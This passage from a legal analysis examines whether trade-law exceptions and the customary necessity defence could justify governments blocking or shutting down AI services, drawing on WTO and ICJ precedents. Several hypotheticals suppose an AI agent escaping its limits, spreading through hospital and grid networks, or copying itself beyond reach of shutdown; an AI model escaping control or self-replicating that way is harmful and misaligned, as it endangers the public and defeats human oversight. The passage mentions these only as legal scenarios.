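Garg notes that panels would struggle to judge how serious an imminent cyber threat was, because the technology changes quickly and the vulnerabilities may be unknown. They would have the same difficulty with an AI model whose abilities nobody fully understands. This uncertainty should lead panels to give a government more leeway in estimating the danger, but the government would still need evidence of a crisis between states.

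Some regional agreements avoid part of the difficulty by listing other circumstances. The agreement linking the European Union with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein covers "serious internal disturbances affecting the maintenance of law and order", so blackouts and riots at home could be enough. Some agreements, including RCEP, protect critical public infrastructure, but one version that Garg quotes covers only "deliberate attempts" to disable or degrade it. That wording covers a hacker who uses an AI model to attack a water plant, but probably not an AI agent that disables the plant by mistake while carrying out a harmless instruction.

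Garg also suggests that clauses about "serious international tension" are wider than the GATT's "emergency". That now looks doubtful, because the panel in the Hong Kong case relied on very similar words in the French and Spanish texts to make the GATT test stricter.

### Would any technology dispute qualify?

One objection to a broad reading is that every advanced AI model has some military use and could cause some serious harm. If capability were enough to invoke the exception, a government could exclude a foreign rival's models whenever it liked. China makes a similar complaint about the American chip controls, arguing that the United States is stretching the security exception to preserve its technological "leadership".

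Defenders of a broad reading usually answer that states must act in good faith. This is only a partial answer, because a government has a plausible security motive for nearly any restriction on a powerful AI model, even if it also has a commercial one.

A panel would do better to draw the line when it decides whether an emergency exists. It could treat a danger with no hostile state behind it as an emergency if serious harm was under way in more than one country, the danger had badly disrupted dealings between governments, and other states or international bodies had recognised the crisis. It could also require that the exception end when the crisis does. An AI incident on the scale of a pandemic could then qualify, but a race for better chips or chatbots could not.

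The text does not mention hostility, so it can be read to include emergencies that involve none. A state that closes its networks to its neighbours because an AI agent is spreading through them has a serious problem in its international relations, even if nobody wished it harm. But this reading goes further than the Hong Kong ruling, and a government planning a shutdown cannot count on a panel to adopt it.

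### Two shutdowns under the panels' test

In the first hypothetical case, an AI agent that a foreign company runs for its customers breaks out of its limits, spreads through hospital and power networks in three countries, and causes blackouts in which patients die. One of the countries orders internet providers to block the company's service but leaves a similar domestic service online. In one version, the company's home government helps contain the agent. In the other, it denies the evidence and protects the company, and the affected states recall their ambassadors and impose sanctions.

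The other example is the export cut-off of June 2026. Both examples assume that the complaining government has proved a breach. The panel in the Hong Kong case required that proof before it considered the exception, reasoning that without a breach there is nothing to justify.

| Step | Blocked service, governments cooperate | Blocked service, relations collapse | June 2026 export cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
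| Emergency in international relations | Probably fails | Probably passes | Probably fails |
| Action taken during it | Passes only if there was an emergency | Passes | Passes only if there was an emergency |
| Security interest stated clearly enough | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |
| Plausible link to that interest | Probably passes | Probably passes | Passes for Mythos 5, doubtful for Fable 5 |

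#### The blocked service

If the governments are cooperating, the blocking state's best argument is that the blackouts created what the Russian ruling called "general instability". A panel that followed the Hong Kong ruling would probably reply that relations between the states were working well. The defence would then fail at the first step, even though people had died and the block was a reasonable response.

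The result changes when relations collapse, because the recalled ambassadors and sanctions are the kind of evidence that persuaded the panel in the Saudi case. It would also help if the Security Council or a regional organisation had described the incident as a threat to peace. The state should also have acted after the crisis between the governments began. If it blocked the service on Monday and relations collapsed on Friday, the original order came too early, though the state could argue that keeping the block in place from Friday was a continuing action.

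The government's interest is in protecting its people and hospitals from the agent. The main weakness in the link between the block and that interest is the domestic service. If that service has the same fault, the complainant will ask why the state left it running. The state would have a good answer if the service's operator had already installed a fix or if officials could inspect its servers. The complainant might also show that the agent had copied itself onto other machines, so blocking the company's website achieved nothing. But the plausibility test is lenient, and a block that cut the agent off from even some of its instructions would probably pass.

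If the blocked company were American, the US government would be in an awkward position because USTR still defends the view that the exception is self-judging. Abbott argued during the pandemic that this view should bar the United States from challenging another state's use of the exception. A panel probably wouldn't go that far and would apply its own test to every state, but the blocking state would certainly quote the American view.

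#### The export cut-off

The June order rested on a fear of foreign military intelligence, so the United States would need to show a grave crisis involving a country such as China or Russia. China is a poor choice because governments that can bargain over export controls have not reached a breakdown in relations, at least by the standard of the Hong Kong case. Jaffe recounts that in a November 2025 deal, the United States suspended one of its export rules for a year and China eased its controls on critical minerals.

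The conflict between Russia and Ukraine is a better choice, because a panel has already accepted it as an emergency and the emergency need not involve the complaining state. The United States would have to show that the conflict was still grave enough in June 2026 and that the security interest behind the order arose from it. The Commerce Department's letter would not help much, because it gave no supporting facts.

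The stated interest is to keep powerful models away from foreign military intelligence, which is clear enough to compare with the order. The order plausibly serves that interest for Mythos 5, given the model's exceptional hacking ability. The order's worldwide scope can also be explained, since a buyer in a friendly country could resell access. The link is weaker for Fable 5, because a Chinese model did the same thing in Anthropic's tests. Officials could say they did not know this on 12 June, but that excuse became less convincing each day they kept the restriction in place.

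The military-supply clause would give the United States a better chance, because it does not require an emergency. If the panel had found a breach of the GATT's ban on export restrictions, it must already have treated access to the models as a product, so the GATT version of the clause would apply. On Ikeda's test, Mythos 5 is highly sensitive, but only selected partners had it, which made diversion less likely. Fable 5 was open to the public, so a foreign military could easily have obtained it, but it had strong safeguards and overwhelmingly civilian users. The United States would have a respectable argument for restricting Mythos 5 but a poor one for restricting Fable 5. For either model, a licence requirement limited to users in countries with a documented risk of diversion would be much easier to defend than one that covered all foreigners.

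## Would the health and safety exceptions protect a shutdown better?

A government that shuts down a dangerous foreign AI service while on good terms with the developer's home country would usually have a better chance of defending the shutdown under the general exceptions than under the security exception. The general exceptions are trade-treaty clauses that permit measures for health, safety, public order and similar aims, and they don't require a war or an international emergency. But panels review these measures more closely, asking whether a milder measure would have worked and whether the government treated equally dangerous domestic systems the same way. METI, Japan's trade ministry, concluded in 2019 that defences under the general exceptions had failed in most precedents.

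### The two stages of the defence

Article XX of the GATT and Article XIV of the GATS each list permitted aims under an opening paragraph that applies to all of them. A state must first show that its measure serves a listed aim and is closely enough connected to it. For the aims most relevant to AI, this means the measure must be "necessary". The state must then satisfy the opening paragraph, which forbids applying the measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where similar conditions prevail, or to a disguised restriction on trade.

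Three of the GATS aims could cover an AI shutdown: protecting human life or health, maintaining public order, and securing compliance with other laws, such as those on fraud or safety. A footnote limits the public-order exception to "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. That would cover a service that helps its users black out a city but not one that gives bad tax advice. The GATT's list includes life, health and public morals but not public order, so a state that banned imports of a robot containing a dangerous model would probably have to show a danger to life.

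### How a panel decides what is necessary

The general exceptions omit the words "which it considers" before "necessary", so the panel decides for itself whether a measure is necessary. The leading case on services is the remote-gambling dispute, in which Antigua and Barbuda challenged three US federal laws. The WTO Appellate Body explained in 2005 that a panel starts with the importance of the measure's aim, then considers how much the measure contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. Finally, the panel compares the measure with possible alternatives. The customary necessity defence, despite its similar name, uses a different test.

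An alternative counts only if it is "reasonably available". It must give the state the level of protection it has chosen, and the state must be able to adopt it without prohibitive cost or substantial technical difficulty. The state makes an initial case that its measure is necessary, the complainant proposes an alternative, and the state then explains why that alternative would not do. The state does not have to identify and rule out every possible alternative. This suits an emergency, because officials with a few hours to act cannot document every option they rejected.

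The United States won this stage of the gambling case. Its laws served important aims, such as preventing money laundering, fraud and underage gambling. The panel had also accepted that remote gambling raises special concerns because of its speed, volume, international reach, anonymity and the ease with which new operators can enter the market. AI services share most of these features.

The panel had nevertheless ruled against the United States for refusing to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed that finding, reasoning that talks have uncertain results and so cannot be compared with a ban. A government can therefore argue that blocking an AI service was necessary even if it did not first negotiate with the developer's home state.

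### How much proof of danger is enough?

In 1996 France banned asbestos and products containing it, with narrow exceptions. Canada, which exported asbestos, argued that France had not quantified the risk and could have relied on safe handling practices, known as "controlled use". The WTO Appellate Body rejected both arguments in 2001.

It held that a state may describe a risk in qualitative terms, without putting a number on it, and may choose its own level of protection. France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, and controlled use was not a real alternative because it would have left a significant risk. France could also allow substitute fibres that were less dangerous but not completely safe. A government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific view if it comes from "qualified and respected sources".

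This is very helpful to a government facing a new AI danger, since researchers disagree about how much some models help an attacker and nobody can give a reliable probability of disaster. But the evidence against asbestos was overwhelming. International bodies had recognised it as a carcinogen since 1977, and all four of the panel's experts agreed that it endangered health. A government relying on a single laboratory test of an AI model would have much weaker evidence if the test was only a few days old and the developer disputed it.

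In 2022, a panel rejected Türkiye's claim that a rule favouring locally made medicines protected health by preventing shortages, because it found the risk of a long-term shortage too hypothetical. A government can probably act before an AI system has hurt anyone, but it needs some concrete sign of danger, such as a working attack that testers reproduced.

### Aims that look invented afterwards

A panel also checks whether the stated aim was the real one. The most thorough recent check concerned the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate and energy law of 2022. The Act gave clean-energy projects a tax credit, plus a bonus if they used only American steel and iron and enough American components. China complained. The United States did not contest that the bonus broke WTO rules, but argued that it protected American public morals from Chinese practices such as forced labour, theft and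 unfair competition.

The panel rejected this defence on 30 January 2026. Galbraith and Wu (2026), in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, explain that the panel looked for the measure's actual purpose in its text, its legislative history and the way the bonus worked. The panel accepted that forced labour and theft can offend public morals. But the Act and its regulations never mentioned morals, and senior officials had promoted the bonus as industrial policy.

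The design of the bonus did not fit the moral argument either. A project built with Chinese steel still received the basic credit, while steel from American allies did not qualify for the bonus, even though those allies also objected to forced labour. The panel rejected the defence before reaching the question of necessity.

Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, cites an earlier case in which Colombia defended a tariff as a measure against money laundering. Colombia's only supporting statements were made after the dispute began, and the panel gave them little weight. Naidu also notes that in February 2026 the United States appealed the Inflation Reduction Act ruling "into the void", meaning to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body, so the ruling is not binding.

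The reasoning is still a clear warning to anyone drafting an AI shutdown order. The June letter to Anthropic cited foreign military intelligence. If a government blocked a service on that ground alone and later told a panel it had been protecting hospital patients, the panel would want to know why the order did not mention patients. An order that might need both defences should state both reasons and the facts behind each. Officials should also avoid exemptions that contradict their claims of danger. A ministry that calls a model too dangerous for the public but lets favoured local companies keep using it would have to explain why those companies posed less risk.

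### Is there an urgent route for technical rules?

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers mandatory technical rules for goods. If a draft rule could significantly affect trade and isn't based on an international standard, a state normally has to announce it, notify other members and give them time to comment. Article 2.10 lets the state skip these steps if it faces, or may soon face, an urgent problem of safety, health, the environment or national security. It must still notify the other members immediately after adopting the rule and hear their comments.

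The agreement would rarely apply to an AI shutdown, because it does not cover services and most people use AI models as a service. It also applies only to technical regulations, which are documents that lay down product characteristics. In the asbestos case, the WTO Appellate Body said that a ban on asbestos fibres alone might not have qualified, but the French decree did because it also required all products to be free of asbestos. By the same logic, an order to take one named model offline is probably not a technical regulation, though a rule that no car or medical device on the market may run a model with a certain fault probably is.

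Even then, Article 2.10 only excuses the lack of notice. The rule still must not discriminate or restrict trade more than necessary. This agreement is more permissive than the security exceptions in one respect, because it lists national security as a legitimate aim of a technical rule without requiring an international emergency.

### Would throttling have been enough?

In the earlier example, a ministry blocks a foreign AI service after tests show that it helps users break into power-station control systems. Preventing such break-ins is as important an aim as a panel is likely to see. The block helps, though less than the ministry would like, because determined attackers can reach the service through a private network or switch to another model. The parties will therefore argue mostly about alternatives to the block.

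The complaining government could suggest throttling, or limiting how many requests each user can send. Throttling would slow an automated attack that needs thousands of attempts, but it would do little if an attacker could learn how to open a circuit breaker from a single answer. Access limits are a more serious alternative. The service could stay open only to customers who have proved their identity, or refuse all questions about industrial control systems.

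If the firm will not cooperate, the ministry has a good argument that the narrower measures are largely unavailable in practice. Most of them depend on the foreign firm changing its own system and letting someone check the result. A local internet provider can block a website, but it generally cannot read encrypted prompts and remove only the dangerous ones.

A shutdown is harder to defend once the firm offers a fix. In over 99 per cent of cases, Anthropic's new filter stopped the technique that had worried the US government. A ministry could still argue that a failure rate of just under 1 per cent is too high when the target is a power grid, and the asbestos ruling would support that argument if the ministry had really chosen to accept almost no risk. The argument would be much weaker if the ministry tolerated the same failure rate in other models.

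### The domestic model that stays online

If the ministry leaves an equally capable domestic service running, its case is weaker at both stages. Leaving it running suggests that the ministry never chose a near-zero level of risk, which makes throttling look like a reasonable alternative after all. It is also the kind of discrimination that the opening paragraph forbids.

The United States lost the gambling case on this point alone. A separate federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that its ban applied equally to foreign and domestic firms. But the WTO Appellate Body refused to infer discrimination from a few uneven prosecutions without knowing how many suppliers there were and why officials had not prosecuted some of them. A regulator that is slow to act against a local firm therefore has some protection if it applies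 one neutral safety threshold to every model, but not if its order names a single foreign model.

A government may have a good reason to treat foreign firms differently. *Public Policy Defences in the Name of Security* (Bao, 2026) describes a dispute over European Union rules for companies that run gas and electricity networks. Operators under foreign control had to show that they would not endanger the EU's energy supply, while domestically controlled operators did not. In 2018 a panel accepted that the rule was necessary for public order, because a foreign government might pressure an operator to act against its own commercial interests. The panel did not require identical checks for both groups, but it rejected the defence because domestic operators can also have business or family ties abroad, and the EU did not assess them at all for the risk of foreign pressure.

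That ruling is under appeal and not binding, but its reasoning applies well to AI. If officials fear that a foreign government will order a developer to tamper with its model, foreign control justifies stricter checks. The owner's nationality is irrelevant if they fear what the model can do in any user's hands. The ministry in the power-station example has the second fear, so it should test the domestic model too. It could then treat the two models differently for a reason related to the danger, such as only one having a tested filter.

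Evidence of danger can also help the state earlier, when the panel decides whether there is discrimination to excuse. The WTO Appellate Body held in the asbestos case that health risks can make two products unlike, partly because buyers may avoid the dangerous one. One of its members found it hard to imagine market evidence that could outweigh the deadliness of asbestos. Buyers have less reason to avoid a dangerous AI model, because the harm usually falls on other people.

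### Choosing between the two routes

A state can plead both exceptions and can use different ones for different measures. In the Inflation Reduction Act case, the United States relied on the public morals exception for the bonus credits but on the security exception for a rule excluding certain foreign suppliers from an electric vehicle tax credit (USTR 2025). The panel never ruled on the security argument because the United States ended the vehicle credit and China dropped that part of its complaint.

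The better exception for blocking the service depends mainly on relations between the governments and on what happens to the domestic model. The table covers only cases where the model is dangerous and no milder measure would have worked.

| Situation | Security exception | General exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Governments cooperate, and the state treats domestic models alike | Probably fails | Probably succeed |
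| Governments cooperate, but an equally dangerous domestic model stays online | Probably fails | Probably fail |
| Relations collapse, and the state treats domestic models alike | Probably succeeds | Probably succeed |
| Relations collapse, but an equally dangerous domestic model stays online | Probably succeeds | Probably fail |

The security exception has no separate rule against discrimination, which explains the last row. It also expressly lets a state withhold sensitive information. Under the general exceptions, a ministry that refuses to describe its tests may not be able to show why a filter would not have worked.

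### Do security claims belong under these clauses?

Some scholars worry that governments will bring security claims under clauses written for other purposes. Bao notes that calling something a security issue can make exceptional measures seem natural and that a vague security claim can disguise protectionism. In the energy case, Russia objected that the EU had left "security of energy supply" undefined to keep its options open. The panel thought the meaning was clear enough and went on to review necessity. Bao and other scholars consider that review unusually cursory.

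The same thing could happen with AI. If a law lets officials block any model that threatens "AI security", and the government then defends a block as necessary for AI security, the test is close to circular. A panel should ask the government to identify a specific harm, such as an attack on the grid, and judge whether the block is necessary to prevent it.

Bao nevertheless thinks WTO tribunals have struck the right balance, since they take new security concerns seriously but still closely examine discrimination based on origin. That balance seems right when a government favours its own firms. It is less reassuring when a state has no AI developers to favour and blocks far more than it needs to, because only a careful review of necessity would catch that.

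Galbraith and Wu suggest that the Inflation Reduction Act ruling may push governments towards the security exception, where panels defer to them more. But panels give that deference only after a state has shown that an emergency exists. Naidu is concerned about the American proposal to make the exception entirely self-judging, which she thinks would mostly benefit countries powerful enough to use it. If WTO members adopted the proposal, a government with a weak case for an AI shutdown would have little reason to use the general exceptions, since it could avoid their tests by invoking security.

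## When does the customary necessity defence excuse a shutdown?

A state whose treaty exceptions fail, or whose treaty has none, can still plead necessity under customary law. Under the conditions in Article 25 of the ILC Articles, necessity could excuse a short shutdown of an AI system that is already doing severe damage and that nobody else can stop in time. It would probably not excuse a shutdown based on what a system might do one day, however severe the possible harm.

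The defence has one large advantage over the WTO's emergency clause because it doesn't require a crisis between governments. An escaped AI agent that disables hospitals can create a necessity even if every government involved is helping to contain it.

The state must satisfy six conditions:

1. It is protecting an essential interest.
2. A grave and imminent peril threatens that interest.
3. Breaking the obligation is the only way to protect the interest.
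4. The breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
5. The obligation does not exclude the defence.
6. The state has not contributed to the situation.

A court decides whether the state has met these conditions, so the state cannot rely on its own opinion as it can under a self-judging clause.

### Why Hungary lost the Danube case

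The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's 1997 *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)*. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build two sets of dams and locks on the Danube, a large one at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and a smaller one downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary. According to Hungary, the Gabčíkovo power plant would hold back the river and release it twice a day, when demand for electricity was highest. Nagymaros would smooth out the surges.

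Hungary came to fear that the project would lower groundwater around Gabčíkovo and wipe out wetland plants and animals. It also expected riverbed erosion near Budapest to damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of the city's water. It suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned the site in October.

Czechoslovakia offered to negotiate environmental guarantees, restrict the twice-daily releases and allow another 15 months for Nagymaros, if Hungary resumed preparatory work upstream. The talks failed, and Czechoslovakia began building a diversion on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty terminated, and that October Czechoslovakia dammed the river.

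The International Court of Justice readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, but found that Hungary had not established a peril. Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had reported in 1989 that it lacked adequate knowledge of the environmental risks, could not say that harm would certainly follow and wanted more studies. The Court held that uncertainty, however serious, could not by itself prove that a peril existed. The dangers from the Nagymaros reservoir also depended on how the two countries would run the power plant, which they had not yet agreed. The riverbed near Budapest's wells had already reached its planned depth before 1980, because builders had dug materials out of it.

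The peril was not imminent either. The Court equated imminence with "immediacy" or "proximity", which is much more than a possibility. It added that a distant peril can still be imminent if the harm is already "certain and inevitable" when the state acts. By that test, a reservoir is an imminent peril today if engineers can show that it will poison a city's wells in twenty years.

Hungary also had other options. It could have added gravel to the river to replace what had eroded, or purified river water for Budapest. Purification would have been more expensive, but the Court said the extra cost did not matter. Upstream, Hungary could have used a dam it controlled on its own territory to regulate part of the flow.

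Finally, Hungary had helped create the situation. It had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, asked in 1983 to slow the work, mainly for economic reasons, agreed in February 1989 to speed it up, and suspended it three months later. The Court would have rejected the plea on this ground even if the necessity had been genuine.

The International Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), records that Czechoslovakia was entitled to prepare its diversion but not to put it into operation, and that each side had to compensate the other.

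The Court never decided which side's scientists were right, because even Hungary's own evidence did not establish necessity. A government that shut down an AI system based on alarming but inconclusive studies would face much the same problem. If its own safety institute had just asked for more time to investigate, the opposing state would cite that request against it.

### The bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*

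The *Torrey Canyon* incident is the closest to a successful use of necessity, though it never reached a court. In March 1967 the Liberian oil tanker ran onto rocks off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After several other attempts to deal with the spill failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. No state protested, and the International Law Commission later cited the incident in support of Article 25.

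The facts fit the conditions unusually well. Oil was already in the sea, so the peril was clearly not speculative, and Britain had not caused the accident. The ship was a wreck, so bombing it did little harm to Liberia or the owner.

The closest AI equivalent is an agent already disabling hospital networks from rented servers in a foreign-owned data centre, where officials order the whole facility offline only after narrower steps fail. A government that shut down the facility immediately might face just as grave a danger, but it could not show, as Britain could, that it had tried alternatives and they had failed.

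However, the precedent is weaker than it looks. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, points out that Britain never pleaded necessity, and he doubts that other states' silence shows they accepted a legal rule. States also quickly negotiated a convention on oil spills, concluding it in 1969. Sloane suggests they may have preferred clear rules to letting the affected country judge the next case for itself. The convention lets a coastal state act on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution, normally after consulting the ship's flag state. No comparable treaty exists for AI, so a government facing an escaped AI agent has to rely on the general necessity defence.

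### Which interests are essential?

The requirement that an essential interest be at stake is the easiest condition for a state to meet. The Commission declined to list essential interests in advance and did not limit them to a state's survival. Its examples include the environment and the safety of civilians. In 1893, for instance, Russia banned seal hunting in an area of the high seas because it feared that hunters would exterminate the herd. Working hospitals, electricity and drinking water would certainly qualify, and a national payment system probably would.

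A domestic AI industry's market share is a much less convincing example of an essential interest. Guinea argued necessity on economic grounds after it arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off its coast, for breaking customs law. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found no evidence of a grave and imminent peril. It added that extending customs law that far out to sea was not the only way to protect Guinea's tax revenue, however essential that revenue was.

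The interest can also belong to the international community as a whole, and human survival is the clearest example. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). A government could cite him to show that the interest is widely shared, but a warning that something "could" happen does not establish a peril.

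### Does a small chance of enormous harm count?

Article 25 treats gravity and imminence as separate requirements, so a very grave harm does not make up for a lack of imminence. Suppose good evidence shows a 1 per cent chance that an AI system will kill a million people within a year. The expected toll of 10,000 deaths would give a government strong reason to act, but would not by itself satisfy Article 25. A 1 per cent chance of harm that is years away falls far short of "certain and inevitable".

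A government would have a better argument if the danger were already present. The International Court of Justice accepted that a peril is a risk of damage, not damage that has already happened. For example, people living above an unexploded wartime bomb are in peril even if most such bombs never go off. The Court demanded certainty only for harms that are still far off. The International Law Commission also accepted that some uncertainty does not necessarily rule out the defence, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

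The source of the danger and the quality of the evidence therefore matter more than the exact probability. An AI agent inside a grid operator's network with stolen administrator passwords is like the bomb, because it could cause a blackout at any moment even if it probably won't. A survey in which researchers give a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from some future model shows only that informed people are worried. A model that can break into power station systems in laboratory tests falls between the two. The case for shutting it down would be much stronger if police found a group preparing to use it in an attack.

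A small chance of disaster is not enough to excuse a breach under Article 25. If it were, almost any state could escape almost any treaty, since someone can nearly always describe a disaster that performance might cause. A state that waits for proof may act too late to prevent an irreversible catastrophe, but Article 25 only limits when it may breach its international obligations. The state can still take every precaution those obligations allow, and an even-handed shutdown often breaches none of them.

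Tribunals should nevertheless consider when the last chance to act will pass. If an AI system will copy itself tonight to places where no one can shut it down, the need to act is immediate even if the harm will come months later. Hungary had no such deadline, because the works were unfinished and negotiations could continue. No court has adopted this reading, and the state would still have to prove that the system was dangerous.

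### Is a shutdown the only way if the developer would act?

The third condition is stricter than the WTO's test, under which a state may reject an alternative as prohibitively expensive. Under Article 25, a lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it is more costly or less convenient. The Commission also counts cooperation with other states or through international organisations as a possible alternative.

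If the developer would switch the system off when asked, an order that breaches a treaty is not the only way to remove the danger. Officials should therefore contact the company first, unless even a short delay would be dangerous. If another state had a valid claim over the June 2026 directive and the United States pleaded necessity, a tribunal would certainly ask whether officials could have achieved the same result by agreement, since Anthropic later cooperated on a fix.

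Sometimes an offer of help is not enough, because the company has no control over the copies its customers run, as in the Brown University scenario, or because it needs two weeks to build a fix. In the second case, the shutdown could be the only way to protect the public for those two weeks, but not afterwards.

The order must also go no further than necessary. If disconnecting an agent from the electricity network would stop the attack, a nationwide block on the company's service is excessive. A block can also do too little to protect the public, for instance when anyone can download the model weights from servers abroad.

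If tribunals read "only way" literally, the defence would rarely apply, because any alternative would defeat it. Hospitals can go back to paper records, and a grid operator can run its substations by hand, at least for a while. The alternatives in the Danube case were more realistic, because treating the water would have protected Budapest's supply about as well as abandoning the dam. A sensible tribunal would count only alternatives that could protect the same interest in the time available. But tribunals in the investment cases against Argentina disagreed about how literally to read the phrase, so a government cannot count on the sensible reading.

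### What if foreign hospitals depend on the system?

Suppose a government orders a domestic developer to switch off a model everywhere because an attacker is using it against the country's power grid. Hospitals abroad use the model to sort emergency patients, and grid operators there use it to balance supply and demand. The government avoids a blackout at home, but patients die in a neighbouring country.

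Read literally, Article 25 excludes the defence in that case because the shutdown seriously impaired the neighbour's essential interest, no matter how much good it did. The Commission, however, explained the condition as requiring the interest the state protects to outweigh the competing interests on a reasonable assessment, not only from the state's own point of view. On that reading, a shutdown that saved thousands of lives could be excused even though it caused a few deaths abroad. The International Court of Justice did not need to apply this condition to Hungary, so its judgment gives little guidance.

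The comparative reading is better when a danger threatens several countries at once. If the attacker could turn the same model against the neighbour's grid, the shutdown protects the neighbour too, and a court should count that benefit. Under the literal reading, one state's dependence on a dangerous system could prevent every other state from stopping it. But officials are likely to underestimate deaths in other countries, so they should have to show that they considered the foreign users.

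The condition protects both the states to which the acting state owes the obligation and the international community as a whole. If a cut-off breaches a trade agreement with Canada, harm to Canadian hospitals counts directly. Because Kenya is not a party to the agreement, harm to Kenyan hospitals counts only if it is serious enough to concern the international community.

The government could reduce the problem by designing its order to, for example, give foreign hospitals a few hours' warning or keep a restricted version running for them. If it could safely have done so and did not, it would also fail the "only way" test, because the order covered more users than necessary.

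### When does a treaty exclude the defence?

A treaty can rule out necessity expressly or by implication. The usual example is humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, states cannot plead necessity to excuse a breach of humanitarian law unless a particular rule allows it, because the drafters already had emergencies in mind. A warring state therefore could not use Article 25 to excuse an attack on an AI system that humanitarian law protects, such as one that runs a hospital's life support. Necessity also cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which no state may depart, such as the ban on aggression.

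Whether the defence applies to trade agreements is more debatable. A complainant would say that the GATS already lists the emergencies in which a member may break its commitments, and that a state that fails the treaty's tests should not get a second chance under custom. Sloane raises the same concern about giving a state "two bites at the apple". The blocking state would reply that an exception does not displace the customary defence unless the treaty shows that the parties intended it to.

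The customary necessity defence may add little in WTO disputes. A state that loses under the GATS health exception because a filter would have worked would also fail Article 25's "only way" test. A state that loses under the emergency clause because there was no conflict between governments can usually turn to the health exception, which is easier to satisfy than Article 25. No WTO panel has yet excused a breach on grounds of customary necessity. The defence is more useful against claims under customary rules and under investment treaties that have no exceptions.

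### Did the state help to cause the danger?

A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation, even if it was not the main cause. This rule is deliberately stricter than the one for force majeure, a defence that a state loses only if the situation is "due" to its own conduct.

Governments are among the biggest customers and sponsors of AI developers, so this condition could be a serious obstacle for them. Buying chatbot licences for a tax office would not be a substantial contribution to a disaster involving the same company's model, but commissioning an agent to attack foreign networks and then losing control of it plainly would be. Funding falls between these extremes. A general research grant is remote from the danger, whereas a subsidy for deploying a particular system in hospitals before testing is finished is much closer. Hungary's sudden change of course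 in 1989 is a warning to any government that pays for a faster rollout and orders a shutdown three months later.

It is harder to say whether a failure to regulate counts as contributing to the emergency. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary had contributed "by act or omission", so inaction can be enough. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the right to life and the precautionary principle already require states to regulate AI because of its potential existential risk. Under the precautionary principle, a state should act against a serious threat before the science is settled. If this argument is right, a government that ignored the risk broke the law, and its opponents would have a strong argument that it contributed to the emergency.

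That argument would go too far if it covered every state without a strict AI law, because few governments could then plead necessity, even if they had never hosted a developer. A fairer test is whether the government knew of the particular danger and had the power to reduce it. A ministry that was warned about a model's hacking ability and did nothing for a year would probably fail this test, but a ministry should not fail it merely for deciding against a general licensing scheme.

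The state where the developer is based is therefore more exposed than a state that blocks a foreign service. The home state could have inspected the company, set conditions or stopped the release, while the blocking state may have had no influence over the system before it became available there.

### Lessons from asteroids and solar geoengineering

Lawyers have faced similar problems with other dangers that are unlikely, distant or global. If an asteroid threatened Earth, the dispute would probably be about the remedy. A nuclear explosion might be the only way to deflect a large asteroid at short notice, but the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in outer space. A government that used one might therefore need to plead necessity.

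A government facing a possible asteroid impact would have better evidence of a peril than most AI regulators. In February 2025 astronomers put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3 per cent. Within days, further observations cut it almost to zero. A state that had broken a treaty at the 3 per cent stage would have acted too soon, because it had years left to respond and could have waited for those observations. If an impact had become almost certain, the peril would have been imminent in the Court's sense even though it was seven years away.

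AI regulators cannot calculate an orbit, and their estimates do not reliably converge as they gather data. The comparison still supports a practical rule that a state should learn more before it breaks a treaty, while there is time to do so at little risk. Once further delay would remove the last chance to act, the remaining uncertainty should count less against the state.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, writes that it could also change rainfall, disrupt the monsoon and damage the ozone layer. She argues that the customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders could make deployment unlawful even before any harm occurs. If so, a state that went ahead would need an excuse.

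A state that pleaded necessity for spraying aerosols to cool the climate would have a good case that climate change is a grave peril, and that much of the harm is certain even where it is distant. The other conditions would be much harder to meet. Cutting emissions is a lawful alternative, though an expensive one, and a large emitter has contributed to the problem. If the spraying disrupted the monsoon, it could seriously impair other countries' food supply.

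| | Asteroid certain to hit | Geoengineering by a large emitter | AI agent already disabling hospitals | AI system that might become dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave and imminent peril | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| Only way | Depends on the time left | Probably not | Yes, if the developer cannot stop it | Probably not |
| No serious harm to other states' essential interests | Doubtful if a failed deflection moves the impact to another country | Doubtful | Depends on who relies on the system | Depends on who relies on the system |
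| No contribution | Yes | No | Depends on the state's role | Depends on the state's role |

A sudden AI shutdown also has a close parallel in geoengineering. Abruptly stopping a spraying programme after years of operation would cause temperatures to rise rapidly, which scientists call termination shock. Hospitals and power grids could likewise come to depend so heavily on the AI system running them that switching it off would itself be a disaster. A government would then have to weigh the danger of keeping the system on against the danger of switching it off, and a gradual withdrawal might be easier to excuse than an instant one.

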